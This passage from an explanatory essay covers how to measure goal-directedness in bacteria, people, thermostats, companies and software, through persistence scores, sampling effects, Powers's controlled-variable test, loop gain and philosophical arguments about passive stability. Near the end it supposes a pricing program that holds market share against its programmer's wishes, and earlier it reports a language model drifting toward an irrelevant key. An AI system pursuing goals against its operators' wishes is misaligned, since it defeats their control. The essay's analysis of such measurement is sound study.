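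Persistence was still mostly above zero beyond the range of the heat. Lee and McShea explain that the person could see the edges of the plate and turned back toward unexplored areas before reaching them. R allows only for edges that physically block a move, so it was too low, and avoiding the edges counted as persistence. A tester who knew nothing about fingers and heat might have concluded that the person could sense the source from 30 centimeters away.

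The person's Q was only 0.176, because they spent much of each path searching for the first hint of warmth. The grid also lowered this score a little, because Lee and McShea measured starting distance in a straight line but path length in grid steps. A source three units across and four up was five units away but took at least seven steps to reach.

Lee and McShea do not say whether the person or the bacterium was more goal-directed. Each score describes the pursuit of one goal in one setting, and the two settings had almost nothing in common. Putting the person in the bacterium's channel would not make the comparison fair because, as they note, the person would mainly be concerned about drowning. A useful comparison needs tasks that are alike in the ways that matter to both systems.

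They do conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree. The person's persistence changed with distance from the heat, and the bacteria's Q changed with the position of the goal line. Arghal and colleagues similarly found that their language model made a smaller share of optimal moves the further it was from its target, up to about 20 steps. Once they allowed for grid size and the number of obstacles, distance mattered mainly on larger grids. A score can therefore fall because the task got harder, even if the goal stayed the same.

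Lee and McShea also conclude that goal-directedness is composite, with at least two partly independent components. They cite the bacteria's low persistence and high Q, and the person's high persistence and low Q. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the bacteria's Q is doubtful and Lee and McShea themselves consider the two settings too different to compare. The imaginary zigzagger is a better example of the components' partial independence.

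### How the sampling interval changes the score

Lee and McShea's persistence score of 0.04 for bacteria is based on half-second moves. If they had recorded the same bacteria's positions every 50 seconds, the score could have been nearly ten times as high.

To see why, suppose that each half-second step carries a bacterium an average distance m toward the goal, with random variation around that average. Suppose also that the steps are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s, and that m and s never change. The share of steps that go toward the goal is then Φ(m/s), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. With R = 0.5,

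P = 2Φ(m/s) − 1

A persistence of 0.04 means that Φ(m/s) = 0.52, so m/s is about 0.05. The average movement toward the goal is therefore about a twentieth of the random variation.

Now combine n steps into one. The average movement grows to n × m. The random parts partly cancel each other out, so their standard deviation grows only to √n × s. The ratio of the two is therefore √n times larger than before, and

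P after combining n steps = 2Φ(√n × m/s) − 1

Fifty seconds contain 100 half-second steps, so the ratio rises from 0.05 to 0.5. Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, and P is about 0.38.

| Time between readings | Persistence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.04 |
| 5 seconds | 0.13 |
| 50 seconds | 0.38 |
| 500 seconds | 0.89 |

The bacteria behave identically in every row, but a tester who saw only the bottom row would call them strongly goal-directed, while one who saw only the top row might not notice the bias.

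These figures are illustrations, since real bacteria don't meet the assumptions. Their half-second steps are not independent, and over 500 seconds they could reach the end of the channel. Animals that tend to keep going the same way cause a related problem. *Dynamic Approach to Space and Habitat Use Based on Biased Random Bridges* explains that such an animal seems to drift steadily over short periods even if it has no preferred direction, whereas a real directional bias continues over long ones. A single short path can therefore score close to 1 just because the animal happened to be facing the goal.

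Longer intervals between readings don't always raise the score. A thermostat that has warmed the room keeps the temperature fluctuating around 20°C. If the readings are many time constants apart, they are practically independent, so each is equally likely to be closer to 20°C or farther from it than the one before. Over the whole record, half the moves are then toward the goal and P is zero, however well the thermostat works.

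The interval also affects Q, because widely spaced readings cut the corners off a path. In *Simultaneous observation of intermittent locomotion of multiple fish*, researchers tracked seven wrasse and recalculated the distance they swam using readings from 5 to 300 seconds apart. The measured distance shrank as the interval grew. A shorter measured path generally gives a higher Q, so longer intervals would have made the fish seem to swim more directly.

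Comparing a fast system with a slow one is risky when their readings are spaced differently relative to their time constants. Suppose an analyst reads a trading program's holdings every 2 milliseconds, which is one time constant for the program, and a company's debt once a year, which is a tenth of the company's time constant. The program could get the higher score because of this difference alone. Reading its holdings every 0.2 milliseconds would make the spacing a tenth of a time constant for both.

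Even then, a single score leaves out a lot, so it is better to calculate P and Q at several intervals and report them all. *A random walk model that accounts for space occupation and movements* describes a simple way to do this with GPS tracks of animals. The researchers kept every second reading, then every third, and so on up to every tenth, and checked whether their results changed. Bailey and Claridge (2026), in *Effect of sampling on the descriptive distributions of correlated random walks*, derive how dropping readings changes the step lengths and turning angles of paths in which each step tends to continue in the direction of the last.

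### Where the idea of equifinality came from

Equifinality began as a puzzle about embryos. In 1888, the German biologist Wilhelm Roux destroyed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other cell grew into half an embryo. Roux concluded that each cell carries the instructions for its own part of the body. *On the Heuristic Value of Hans Driesch's Vitalism* (Bolduc, 2023) describes a similar experiment that Driesch then did with sea urchins. He shook two-cell embryos in water until the cells separated. At first each cell developed into half an embryo, as Roux would have expected, but the next morning Driesch found complete swimming larvae of half the normal size.

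Roux replied that the halves had regenerated their missing parts from reserve material in the cell nucleus. Driesch thought this explanation depended on one auxiliary assumption after another. He tried for several years to find a mechanical explanation of his own, then turned in 1899 to vitalism, the view that physics and chemistry can't fully explain life. He came to believe that a nonphysical agent guides the embryo toward its final form.

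The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy showed that Driesch didn't need this agent. Von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, argues that certain open systems, which exchange material with their surroundings, must show equifinality if they settle down at all. In the simplest case, material enters at a constant rate E, and a fixed fraction k of whatever is present leaves in each unit of time. The amount stops changing when inflow and outflow are equal, which happens at

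final amount = E/k

The starting amount does not appear in the formula. Suppose 10 liters of water run into a tub each minute, and 5% of the tub's water drains away each minute. The tub will settle at 200 liters whether it starts with 50 liters or 400. With the tap shut and the drain blocked, the tub is a closed system, and its final amount is the same as its starting amount.

Von Bertalanffy explained the growth of some animals in much the same way. He assumed that an animal builds tissue in proportion to its surface, through which it absorbs food, and breaks tissue down in proportion to its weight. Weight grows faster than surface, so breakdown eventually equals building, and growth stops at a weight that doesn't depend on the starting weight. An animal whose growth was interrupted can therefore still reach the usual size.

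Drack and Pouvreau (2015), in *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*, report that Bertalanffy considered feedback the right model for body temperature and open systems the right model for growth and metabolism. He also hoped that equifinality would distinguish organisms from physical devices, but according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality*, computer models of equifinal behavior have made that distinction less clear.

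Testers can still make Driesch's mistake, which was to observe a common end state and infer that something was aiming at it. The tub also has a common end state, but few people would say it is aiming at 200 liters.

### Common end states without a goal

The tub's inflow and drainage bring the water to the same level from any starting point, so a record of the levels would look much like a record of a system pursuing 200 liters. Watching more tubs fill up won't show which explanation is right, because every run is consistent with both.

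A boundary can also produce a common end state. Suppose several shops use programs that cut prices by 1% every hour, and the sales platform refuses any price below $20. All the prices will end up at $20, wherever they started. The platform's limit causes this, though a tester might mistake $20 for the programs' goal. If the platform lowers the limit to $15, the prices will fall to $15.

Records sometimes omit the cases that ended elsewhere. Imagine 100 companies whose debt has risen to 60% of their assets. Thirty bring it back to about 40%, and the other 70 go bankrupt. A database of surviving companies will show all 30 returning to about 40%, which looks like strong equifinality. Counting the failures reduces the success rate from 100% to 30%.

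Time limits remove cases in the same way. Arghal and colleagues stopped each run of their language model after one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route, mainly to catch runs where the model was stuck going back and forth. This is sensible for their purposes, and they report the failures. But anyone who calculated Q from the successful runs alone, measuring starting distance along the shortest route, would get at least 0.67 however the model chose its moves.

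### What the measures presuppose

Both scores require a fixed goal that the tester already knows. A pricing program whose managers change its target halfway through the recording will score badly against the old target even if it follows the new one perfectly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a different measure that can also work with a set of candidate goals, but someone still has to choose the set. Both scores also assume that the system moves toward its goal, so they can't handle a rabbit running away from a fox.

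When a system is attracted to something besides its assigned target, it can easily look clumsy. In one of Arghal and colleagues' experiments, the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The language model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. Someone who scored only progress toward the target would have counted these moves as ordinary mistakes.

The system also has to stay the same during the recording. Lee and McShea assumed that all their bacteria responded to the chemical in about the same way. A company may change too much over 20 years to meet this condition, and so may an AI program whose developer updates it every month.

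To measure the slope, the tester also needs many paths that start at different distances. The paths should be independent, which is especially hard to achieve with fast AI systems. A thousand copies of a trading program that all react to the same price change provide far less evidence than a thousand separate programs would.

Finally, R has to come from a defensible null model, a description of how the system would behave without the goal. A coin toss, which gives R = 0.5, is often the wrong model. Suppose a company's debt stays at exactly 40% of its assets because nobody borrows or repays anything, but accounting errors scatter the reported figures around 40% with a standard deviation of two points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a report of 44% will be followed by one closer to 40% about 95% of the time. With R = 0.5, the company's persistence at that distance is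 0.91, even though it has corrected nothing. A null model that includes the accounting errors gives R = 0.95, which reduces persistence to zero.

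## Disturbing the system and measuring compensation

A system can look goal-directed in recorded paths even when it isn't correcting anything. A tester who can interfere with the system can get better evidence by disturbing the variable it may be controlling and measuring how much of the disturbance it cancels. William Powers made this into a procedure called the test for the controlled variable.

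### Powers's test, step by step

Suppose a tester suspects that a shop's pricing program keeps the shop's share of sales at 30%.

1. **Name a variable.** The tester picks the share of sales. It has to be something that can rise and fall, so "the shop's success" is too vague.
2. **Predict what a disturbance would do if nothing resisted it.** Past sales suggest that if a rival offers free delivery and the shop keeps its price, the shop's share will fall from 30% to 24%.
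3. **Apply the disturbance.** The tester persuades a rival to offer free delivery.
4. **Compare the actual effect with the prediction.** The share falls only to 29.5%, which is a twelfth of the predicted drop.
5. **Confirm that the system's own actions did the cancelling.** The program must have cut the price by enough to win back the other 5.5 points. If the price never moved, shoppers may just not care about free delivery, and the prediction was wrong.
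6. **Block the system's sensing of the variable.** The tester cuts off the program's sales figures and repeats the disturbance. If the share now falls to 24%, the program was relying on those figures. If the program still compensates, it may be reading the rival's website instead, and the tester has the wrong variable.
7. **Repeat with another variable.** The program might be protecting the number of items sold. A holiday rush raises everyone's sales without changing anyone's share, so it would disturb one variable and leave the other alone.

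Powers (1995), in the fourth step of *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial*, asks for an actual effect that is at most a tenth of the predicted one. This standard is strict, since a system that cancels half of every disturbance would fail it despite clearly compensating. Reporting the share cancelled is therefore more informative than reporting a pass or a fail.

The first four steps alone would not exclude a marble in a bowl, which also resists a push. The fifth and sixth steps are needed for that, but they are often difficult, and testers are most tempted to skip them. If the tester can't block a sensor, misleading it can also work. For example, a candle under a thermostat makes the heater switch off while the rest of the room gets cold, which shows that the thermostat controls the temperature at its own sensor.

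Research on how baseball players catch fly balls shows why the seventh step matters. In *More Mind Readings*, Marken (2001) describes a suggestion that fielders run to control the ball's optical acceleration, which is how quickly its image speeds up or slows down in their view. McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser put video cameras on fielders' shoulders and found that this acceleration varied a lot from one ball to the next, so the fielders were not controlling it. The ball's image followed a nearly straight line whatever path the ball took, and they concluded that fielders control the straightness of that line. Marken later built models of fielders controlling each of these variables and a third, optical velocity. The model that controlled velocity matched real fielders best. A variable can therefore stay steady, and pass the test, as a by-product of controlling something else.

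### Loop gain

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, works out how much of a disturbance a feedback loop will cancel. He needs only two measurable quantities. The *input quantity* is what the system senses, such as the room's temperature, and the *output quantity* is what it does, such as the share of the time the heater runs. Each affects the other:

change in output = U × change in input

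change in input = V × change in output + D

U is how strongly the system responds to its input, V is how strongly its output affects that input, and D is the change the disturbance would cause by itself. Putting the first equation into the second gives

change in input = D / (1 − UV)

The product UV is the *loop gain*. Suppose the house gets a new thermostat that runs the heater 10% more of the time for every tenth of a degree the room cools. U is then −1 per degree. Running the heater all the time warms the room by 30 degrees, so V is 30 and the loop gain is −30. When the outdoor temperature drops by 9 degrees, the room cools by only 9/31, or 0.29 degrees. The heater runs 29% more of the time and makes up the other 8.7 degrees.

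Powers sorts systems into three classes by their loop gain. If the gain is zero, as with the heater on a timer, either the system doesn't respond to its input or its actions don't affect that input, and the disturbance has its full effect. If the gain is positive, the system's actions add to the disturbance. A gain of 0.5 doubles the effect and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At 1 or more, the response grows without limit or keeps oscillating, and the formula no longer applies. If the gain is negative, the system compensates, and the more negative the gain, the smaller the disturbance's remaining effect.

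Powers calls this analysis *quasi-static* because it assumes that the loop settles quickly enough after each change for the tester to ignore the settling. He also considers what happens when a system and its environment take turns, as when a program reads its sales figures once an hour and then acts. With a loop gain of −30, a full response at each turn would reverse the error and make it 30 times larger. The system can be stable only if it moves a fraction of the way each time. It settles in one turn if it moves 1/31 of the way, and never settles if it moves 2/31 or more.

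### The cursor experiments

Powers tried the analysis on people holding a control stick in front of a screen. A short bar of light, the cursor, moved up and down according to the sum of the stick's position and a slowly changing random number. The subjects could see the cursor but not the random number. Powers asked them to keep the cursor level with a row of dots for a minute.

The cursor strayed from its place by about 2% of the screen's range. The stick's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance, with correlations usually above 0.99. Powers matched a simulation to the data and estimated that most practiced subjects had a loop gain of −30 or stronger, meaning they cancelled about 97% of the disturbance. He reports typical results rather than figures for each subject, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than for how well people in general perform.

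In another experiment, the screen showed four cursors, each with its own disturbance, and the stick moved all four. The subject chose one to hold still without telling the computer which. To identify it, Powers calculated how much each cursor would have varied if the stick and the disturbance had been unrelated, and compared this with how much it did vary. His stability measure is zero if the two agree and negative if the cursor varied less than expected. The chosen cursor typically scored between −4 and −9, while the others scored between −1 and 1 in short runs and close to zero in ten-minute runs. When Powers covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it, but covering the other three made no difference.

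Marken used a simpler version of the measure:

stability factor = expected variance / observed variance

where the expected variance is the variance of the person's actions plus that of the disturbance. A factor near 1 means no control and a higher one means some control. In his experiment, two subjects used a joystick that moved a square and a diamond at once. They deliberately moved one of them about and switched to the other when they heard a tone. Nothing in the movements gave away which one they had chosen. Before successive tones, one subject's stability factor for the square was 1.86, 1.14, 2.01, 0.96, 1.96, 0.73 and 1.62, high whenever the square was the intended symbol.

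Marken treated any reading above 1.2 as a sign of control and expected false alarms 5% of the time. In a run where a subject moved the joystick without looking at the screen, one of the seven readings was 1.26. The chance of at least one false alarm in seven readings is about 30%, so a tester who monitors a system continuously shouldn't rely on a single high value.

### The behavioral illusion

A bird whose eyes are fixed in its head turns its head to follow a passing bug. Powers points out that the bird is keeping the bug's image in one place on its retina, and geometry determines how far the head must turn to do that. If an experimenter moves the bug by 10 degrees, the head will turn by 10 degrees, and almost any nervous system that controlled the image well would turn it by the same amount. The experimenter may instead conclude that the bird's nervous system converts the sight of a moving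 bug into a precisely matched head movement. This mistake is the *behavioral illusion*, in which an observer takes a property of the organism's environment for a rule by which the organism responds to a stimulus.

Marken describes a demonstration with two knotted rubber bands. The experimenter pulls one band, and the subject pulls the other to keep the knot over a mark on the table. With identical bands, the subject's finger moves as far as the experimenter's. If the subject gets a thicker band, their finger moves much less. The subject then seems less responsive, although only the band has changed.

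In the house, the heater runs about 3.3% more of the time for each degree that the outdoor temperature falls. That figure depends on the heater's power and the walls, not on the thermostat. Insulation that doubled the heater's effect would lower it to about 1.7% with the same thermostat. Similarly, an analyst who measures how much a pricing program cuts its price for each dollar a rival cuts may mostly be measuring how much shoppers care about price.

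Powers concludes that the illusion undermines the basis of experimental psychology, but his equations support a narrower conclusion, that the organism's own properties are hidden only where control is strong. With a loop gain of −30, making the organism twice as responsive raises the share of the disturbance it cancels only from 97% to 98%, so an experimenter would learn almost nothing about the organism. With a loop gain of −0.5, the same change raises the share from 33% to 50%.

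A tester can use this by changing how the system's actions affect the variable. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, trained six hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then raised the average number of presses per pellet from 5 to 20. If the rats had kept pressing at the same rate, their pellet supply would have fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. Instead they pressed faster, and the supply stayed roughly constant. Yin concludes that they were controlling the rate of reward. A rat controlling how full it felt might have done the same, so the seventh step of the test is still needed.

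### Choosing the speed of the disturbance

Powers's formula leaves out speed because it assumes that the loop has time to settle. Real loops have more time to respond to slow disturbances than to fast ones, so the same system can look as if it controls very well or not at all, depending on how fast the disturbance changes.

The simplest case is an *integrating controller*, which keeps adjusting its action for as long as there is a deviation, at a rate of k times the deviation. Its time constant is 1/k. Suppose the disturbance is a smooth wave with angular frequency w, which is 2π divided by the length of one cycle. Once the system has got used to the wave,

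share left uncancelled = w / √(w² + k²)

This is a case of a general rule in control engineering, which Johansson derives in *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice*. Feedback leaves 1/(1 + loop gain) of a disturbance at each frequency. (Engineers usually count the gain of negative feedback as positive.) An integrating controller's loop gain at frequency w has size k/w, so it is smaller for faster disturbances. The square root appears because the controller's response lags the deviation by a quarter of a cycle.

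Only the length of the cycle relative to the time constant matters:

| Length of one cycle | Company (time constant 10 years) | Trading program (time constant 1 millisecond) | Share left uncancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 time constants | 1 year | 0.1 ms | almost 100% |
| 1 time constant | 10 years | 1 ms | 99% |
| 10 time constants | 100 years | 10 ms | 53% |
| 20 time constants | 200 years | 20 ms | 30% |
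| 100 time constants | 1,000 years | 100 ms | 6% |

Suppose the company with a debt goal of 40% of its assets has customers who pay late every December, so its debt rises by 5 percentage points and falls again over the year. The company's correction would be about 0.08 points, far too small to find in its accounts. The analyst would see the debt rise and fall as if the company had no debt goal, and would wrongly report that it had none. A disturbance with a 200-year cycle would reveal the goal, but would take too long to observe.

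With the trading program, analysts usually make almost the opposite mistake. Suppose customers' orders alone would make its holding swing by 1,000 shares in each direction every 100 milliseconds, but the program's trades reduce the swing to about 63 shares. An analyst who looks only at the smaller swing may conclude that there was nothing to correct. Like the company, the program can also fail to respond when a disturbance is too brief. It has no time to offset orders that come and go within a tenth of a millisecond.

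A doctor's tap below the kneecap is one such brief disturbance. *Living Control Systems*, a review of honeybee behavior, explains the knee jerk as a muscle resisting a stretch. The tap is over before the muscle contracts, so the correction comes too late to cancel anything and appears as a kick. A tester who saw only the kick could easily mistake it for a simple reaction to the tap.

Powers's random disturbance contained swings as fast as one every five seconds. An integrating controller would need a time constant of about 27 milliseconds to have a loop gain of 30 at that speed. People take roughly 200 milliseconds to react to something they see, so his estimate of −30 can only apply to the slower swings.

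An integrating controller meets Powers's standard of a tenfold reduction only if each cycle of the disturbance lasts at least about 63 time constants. That is 63 milliseconds for the program but about 625 years for the company. A lasting push is much more practical, because the controller cancels 90% of its effect within 2.3 time constants, though that is still 23 years for the company. This suggests that testers of slow systems should look for permanent changes, such as a new tax, and ignore seasonal ones.

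If a correction is delayed, it can add to the next swing. If the trading program acted on figures half a millisecond old, a disturbance with a cycle of about 2.7 milliseconds would have an effect around 60% larger than if the program did nothing. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints (2019)* sets out a theorem that a large class of stable loops can reduce disturbances at some frequencies only by amplifying them at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed makes another rise. The simple controller in the table avoids it only because it has no delay and its gain falls off gently at high frequencies.

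A tester who tried only the 2.7-millisecond cycle would find that the program made the disturbance worse and might classify its feedback as positive. Using several speeds prevents this mistake. The cycles should range from well under one time constant to as many time constants as the tester has time for. Plotting how much of the disturbance is left at each speed gives a curve, which is flat at 100% for a timer and drops toward the slow end for a system that compensates.

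Changing the system's target is not a safe substitute for disturbing it. *Limitations for SISO systems*, a set of course notes, describes a system that appears to respond to target changes at up to nearly 30 times the highest frequency at which it can reject disturbances. So managers who see a program respond within a minute to a new sales target can't assume that it corrects disturbances as quickly.

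### Disturbances that are too weak, too strong or expected

The disturbance's predicted effect should be larger than both the ordinary noise in the readings and any dead zone, the range within which the system does not respond. The original thermostat has a one-degree dead zone, so a draft that cools the room by a fifth of a degree may produce no response.

At the other extreme, a disturbance can be too large for the system to cancel, as severe cold is once the heater is running nonstop. Yin's example is a pigeon in a hurricane, which may move just as a rock of the same weight would. He also criticizes an experiment on cuttlefish, which catch prey by shooting out their tentacles. When experimenters pulled the prey away after the strike had begun, the tentacles missed. This could mean that the strike involves no feedback, or just that the experimenters moved the prey too abruptly for the feedback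 to work.

A sensible procedure is to start with a small disturbance and increase it gradually. The tester can then observe any compensation before the system reaches its limit, and learn what that limit is. Starting small is also safer when the system is a business or a live market.

If the system can predict the disturbance, it may compensate in advance. Yin describes rats that repeatedly receive glucose in the stomach after a signal. Eventually, the signal alone lowers their blood sugar, which offsets part of the coming rise. A tester who always gave the signal before the glucose would measure this preparation together with the later feedback and couldn't tell how much each contributed. The tester can measure the preparation by giving the signal without glucose, which would otherwise offset the fall in blood sugar, and the feedback by giving glucose at random times without a signal.

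Regular waves are easy to analyze, but subjects can learn to predict them. A critic suggested to Powers that his subjects had memorized the waves he used at first. Powers thought this was implausible, since they couldn't see the disturbance, but he switched to a random one that repeated only after 37,000 hours. Testers who want to keep the analysis easy can add together several waves of unrelated lengths, so that the total is hard to predict, and measure the response to each wave separately. Prediction also weakens the earlier conclusion about the company. It might arrange a loan every November because it knows that customers pay late in December, and so cancel a yearly disturbance that its ten-year feedback loop is too slow to correct.

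### Systems that rewire themselves

Some systems fail to compensate at first and succeed later, because a slow feedback loop changes how a fast one is connected. In the 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to demonstrate this. It had four units, each with a magnet that could swing away from its central position. Electrical connections between the units let each magnet's movement affect the others, and often brought the magnets back to the center after a small disturbance.

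Sometimes, though, the connections made the magnets swing further out. When a magnet went beyond a set limit, the machine changed its own connections in a sudden step, and it changed them again if the new ones failed too. According to *Principia Cybernetica Web's Homeostat*, it came to rest only when it found a behavior that kept the critical variables within their limits. Ashby called such a system *ultrastable*.

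In a university lecture on Ashby, Di Paolo (2006) distinguishes disturbances that a system's existing connections can handle from those that force the system to reorganize. Swapping the left and right sensors of a light-seeking robot forces it to reorganize, because its old way of steering now takes it away from the light. In Di Paolo's robot, the connections between artificial neurons change when the neurons' activity leaves its normal range, and the robot can learn to steer toward the light again.

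A tester who watched only the first few minutes after the swap would conclude that the robot had no goal or was avoiding the light. How long the tester needs to watch depends on the slow loop's time constant and on luck, and can't be estimated from the fast loop's time constant. If a machine tries new connections at random once an hour, and one set in ten works, it will need ten hours on average, but the tester would have to watch for 29 hours to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed.

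A second disturbance helps identify this kind of system. If the robot takes an hour to recover from the first swap, the tester can leave the sensors swapped and move the light. The robot should now follow the light promptly, because its new connections already work. A system that had drifted back by chance would not have this advantage.

*Closed Loop*, a periodical on control theory in psychology, compares this process to the random tumbles by which *E. coli* finds a better direction. The comparison also applies to a pricing program that its developers retrain every month. If shoppers start to judge the shop by its delivery times, price cuts may stop winning back sales, and the program will fail until the developers give it a new way to respond. A tester who counts the developers as part of the system will find compensation over several months, rather than a failure followed by a replacement.

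### Waiting for natural disturbances

Often the tester can't disturb the system, because it is too large, too expensive or somebody else's. *Living Control Systems* holds that a controlled variable can be identified only by disturbing it, but the disturbance needn't come from the tester. Powers designed his statistical measure partly for natural settings, where many disturbances happen at once.

Suppose that over a winter, the temperature outside the house has a standard deviation of 6°C, and so does the warmth that the heater supplies. If the two were unrelated, their variances would add up to 72, and the room's temperature would have a standard deviation of about 8.5°C. Its actual standard deviation is 0.5°C, which is a variance of 0.25. Marken's stability factor is therefore 72/0.25, or 288. This calculation relies on ordinary changes in the weather, so no experimenter has to disturb the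 house.

The tester needs a record of the disturbance that is separate from the record of the variable, and the disturbance must come from outside the system. A company's debt and spending may move together because the same managers decide both, so a jump in spending is a poor disturbance for testing whether the company controls its debt. A flood or an unexpected court ruling is better, and research on institutions often depends on finding such events.

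The tester should list the events that count as disturbances, and predict their effects, before looking at what the system did. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to keep the events that the system recovered from and find reasons to exclude the rest. The list should also include how long each event lasted compared with the system's time constant. A company's response to one lasting shock may be much better evidence of whether it has a goal than its failure to correct a dozen brief ones.

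Ordinary correlations are especially misleading when looking for a controlled variable. In Powers's experiments, the position of a well-controlled cursor usually had a correlation below 0.1 with the position of the stick, although the cursor was the only information the subject had. The better the control, the less the variable moves, and the remaining movement is mostly noise. An analyst who searches a company's records for the best predictors of its decisions will therefore tend to discard the variable the company is controlling.

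## Telling a goal from passive stability

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, and it ends up there wherever on the side someone lets go of it. It shows both persistence and equifinality, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. The marble has *passive stability*, which means that fixed forces alone bring it back to rest. Critics of behavioral accounts of goals use it in the following argument:

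1. If persistence and equifinality are enough for goal-directedness, anything that shows both is goal-directed.
2. A marble in a bowl shows both.
3. A marble in a bowl is not goal-directed.
4. So persistence and equifinality are not enough.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say either that the marble lacks one of the two properties or that it has a goal. By the usual definitions, it clearly has both properties. Nagel denied that it has a goal, because nearly every process that settles into equilibrium would then have one and the term would no longer distinguish anything. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, adds that broken systems would then have the wrong goals. A house with a broken heater settles at the outdoor temperature from any starting point, but nobody would call that the thermostat's goal.

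Many philosophers have therefore looked for a further condition, and testers need one too. The marble clearly has no goal, but it is much less obvious whether a company's debt returns to 40% of its assets passively, like the marble, or is regulated, like the temperature of a heated house.

### Taylor's criticism of the cybernetic definition

In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined behavior as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. The philosopher Richard Taylor pointed out in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that, by this definition, a motionless object behaves as long as other things move around it.

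Their account of goals was just as broad. They held that a purposeful object heads for a final condition in which it reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with some other object or event. Taylor objected that they never defined "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things have some mutual relation. A marble at rest has such a relation to the bottom of its bowl. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly relying on human purposes.

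Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied that Taylor objected to nearly everything in their 1943 paper. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes an example from their reply, in which a car follows a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis if sensors and machinery steered the car instead of a person. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only a mind can pursue a goal. But it doesn't help with the marble, because the example assumes that the car has a clear purpose, and Taylor was asking how to recognize one. The 1943 paper gives a better answer by requiring an active object to supply its own energy, since the marble returns on energy it got from the push.

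### Nagel's condition and Bedau's pendulums

Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent. Within limits, each variable must be able to take any value at a given moment, whatever the values of the others. Bedau finds it unclear which variables Nagel meant, so he tests several readings on pendulums, which, like the marble, come to rest at the bottom from any side.

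A system can depend on two or more independent variables without having a goal. A test that required only this would exclude an ideal pendulum, but it would pass a pendulum whose weight hangs from a rubber band, because the band's length changes with the air temperature. It would also pass a pendulum hanging from a balloon, because gravity varies slightly with altitude. Neither change gives the pendulum a goal. Most real pendulums would pass too, because things like air resistance affect them.

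Only gravity brings the weight back in the rubber and balloon pendulums. The system that controls the water in a mammal's blood has two restoring processes, since the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. Requiring two independent restoring forces therefore excludes both pendulums but not the blood-water system. Bedau responds with a pendulum that has a steel weight and a magnet underneath. It also meets the requirement, because gravity and magnetism independently pull the weight to the bottom.

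A defender could exclude the magnetic pendulum by requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated, but this would also exclude Nagel's standard example. The kidneys and muscles are not coordinated, because each responds only to the concentration of water in the blood.

Another reading requires the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones. This excludes pendulums, because the laws of nature determine the restoring pull at each displacement. But it also wrongly excludes healthy kidneys, because a system that works well corrects each disturbance by an equal amount.

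Nagel then made an exception for any match that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that swing outward as a steam engine speeds up and partly close its steam valve. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any position of the weights. The match therefore depends on how the parts are connected, not just on the laws of nature. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble. If someone smashes the bowl, pushing the marble no longer produces a matching pull.

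Bedau overlooks a difference between the two cases. Disconnecting the governor removes only the link between the engine's speed and its valve. Steam still drives the engine and the valve still works, but nothing adjusts the valve to the speed. Smashing the bowl removes the restoring force itself. The marble has no separate link to cut, because the slope beneath it pushes it back. Nagel's wording doesn't capture this difference, but a tester can use it.

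The last repair Bedau considers is to require that the causal path from disturbance to correction not be simple and direct. His counterexample is an absurd machine that combines the rubber band, the balloon and the magnet. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge determines the temperature of the rubber band. Despite its complexity, the machine is still a pendulum. Cutting its connection to the bridge would not stop the weight from returning, so that connection contributes nothing to the correction.

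### Value as the missing element

Bedau concludes that the marble is not goal-directed because its behavior lacks value. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor is good for the people who use the engine, but the marble's return need not be good for anything. To support this, he imagines an animal with a marble-and-bowl organ that helps it keep its balance, and a person who uses a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is stable. In both cases the marble moves exactly as before, but it is now part of a goal-directed system.

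Bedau uses "good for" to mean promoting the interests of a being that has interests of its own. He thinks a plant has such interests and the whirlpool over a bathtub drain does not, although both need water to continue. He treats value as a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, and a behavior may meet it if someone only believed or intended the behavior to be valuable.

A defender of a value-free test can answer that the animal adds negative feedback as well as value, because it senses where the marble is and shifts its body. Bedau expects the objection that the larger system makes the difference, and he replies that a marble and bowl inside a complex solar system would still have no goal. But a solar system has neither feedback nor anyone who benefits, so the example can't show which absence explains the lack of a goal.

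A better comparison would be a system that has feedback but benefits nobody. The pricing program is close to this, since it sacrifices profit to hold market share steady, against its programmer's wishes. Bedau's account seems to imply that the program isn't directed at a steady market share. The shop's managers would still want to know that it will reverse any price rise that drives customers away.

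Bedau also says that the marble's movements don't change when they become useful. If so, no behavioral test could detect the difference. A tester can ignore value and still learn whether a system compensates for disturbances, which people need to know to predict what it will do.

### Other proposed dividing lines

The biologist Ernst Mayr thought a process is goal-directed if a program guides it, as a genetic program guides the growth of an embryo. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) object that some birds learn their songs instead of inheriting them, and that a definition shouldn't decide in advance which mechanism biologists will find. The birds are a weak counterexample, because Mayr also allowed for programs that take in learned information. The heater on a timer is a better counterexample, because it follows a program that someone wrote to keep the room warm,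 yet it lets the room cool to 11°C.

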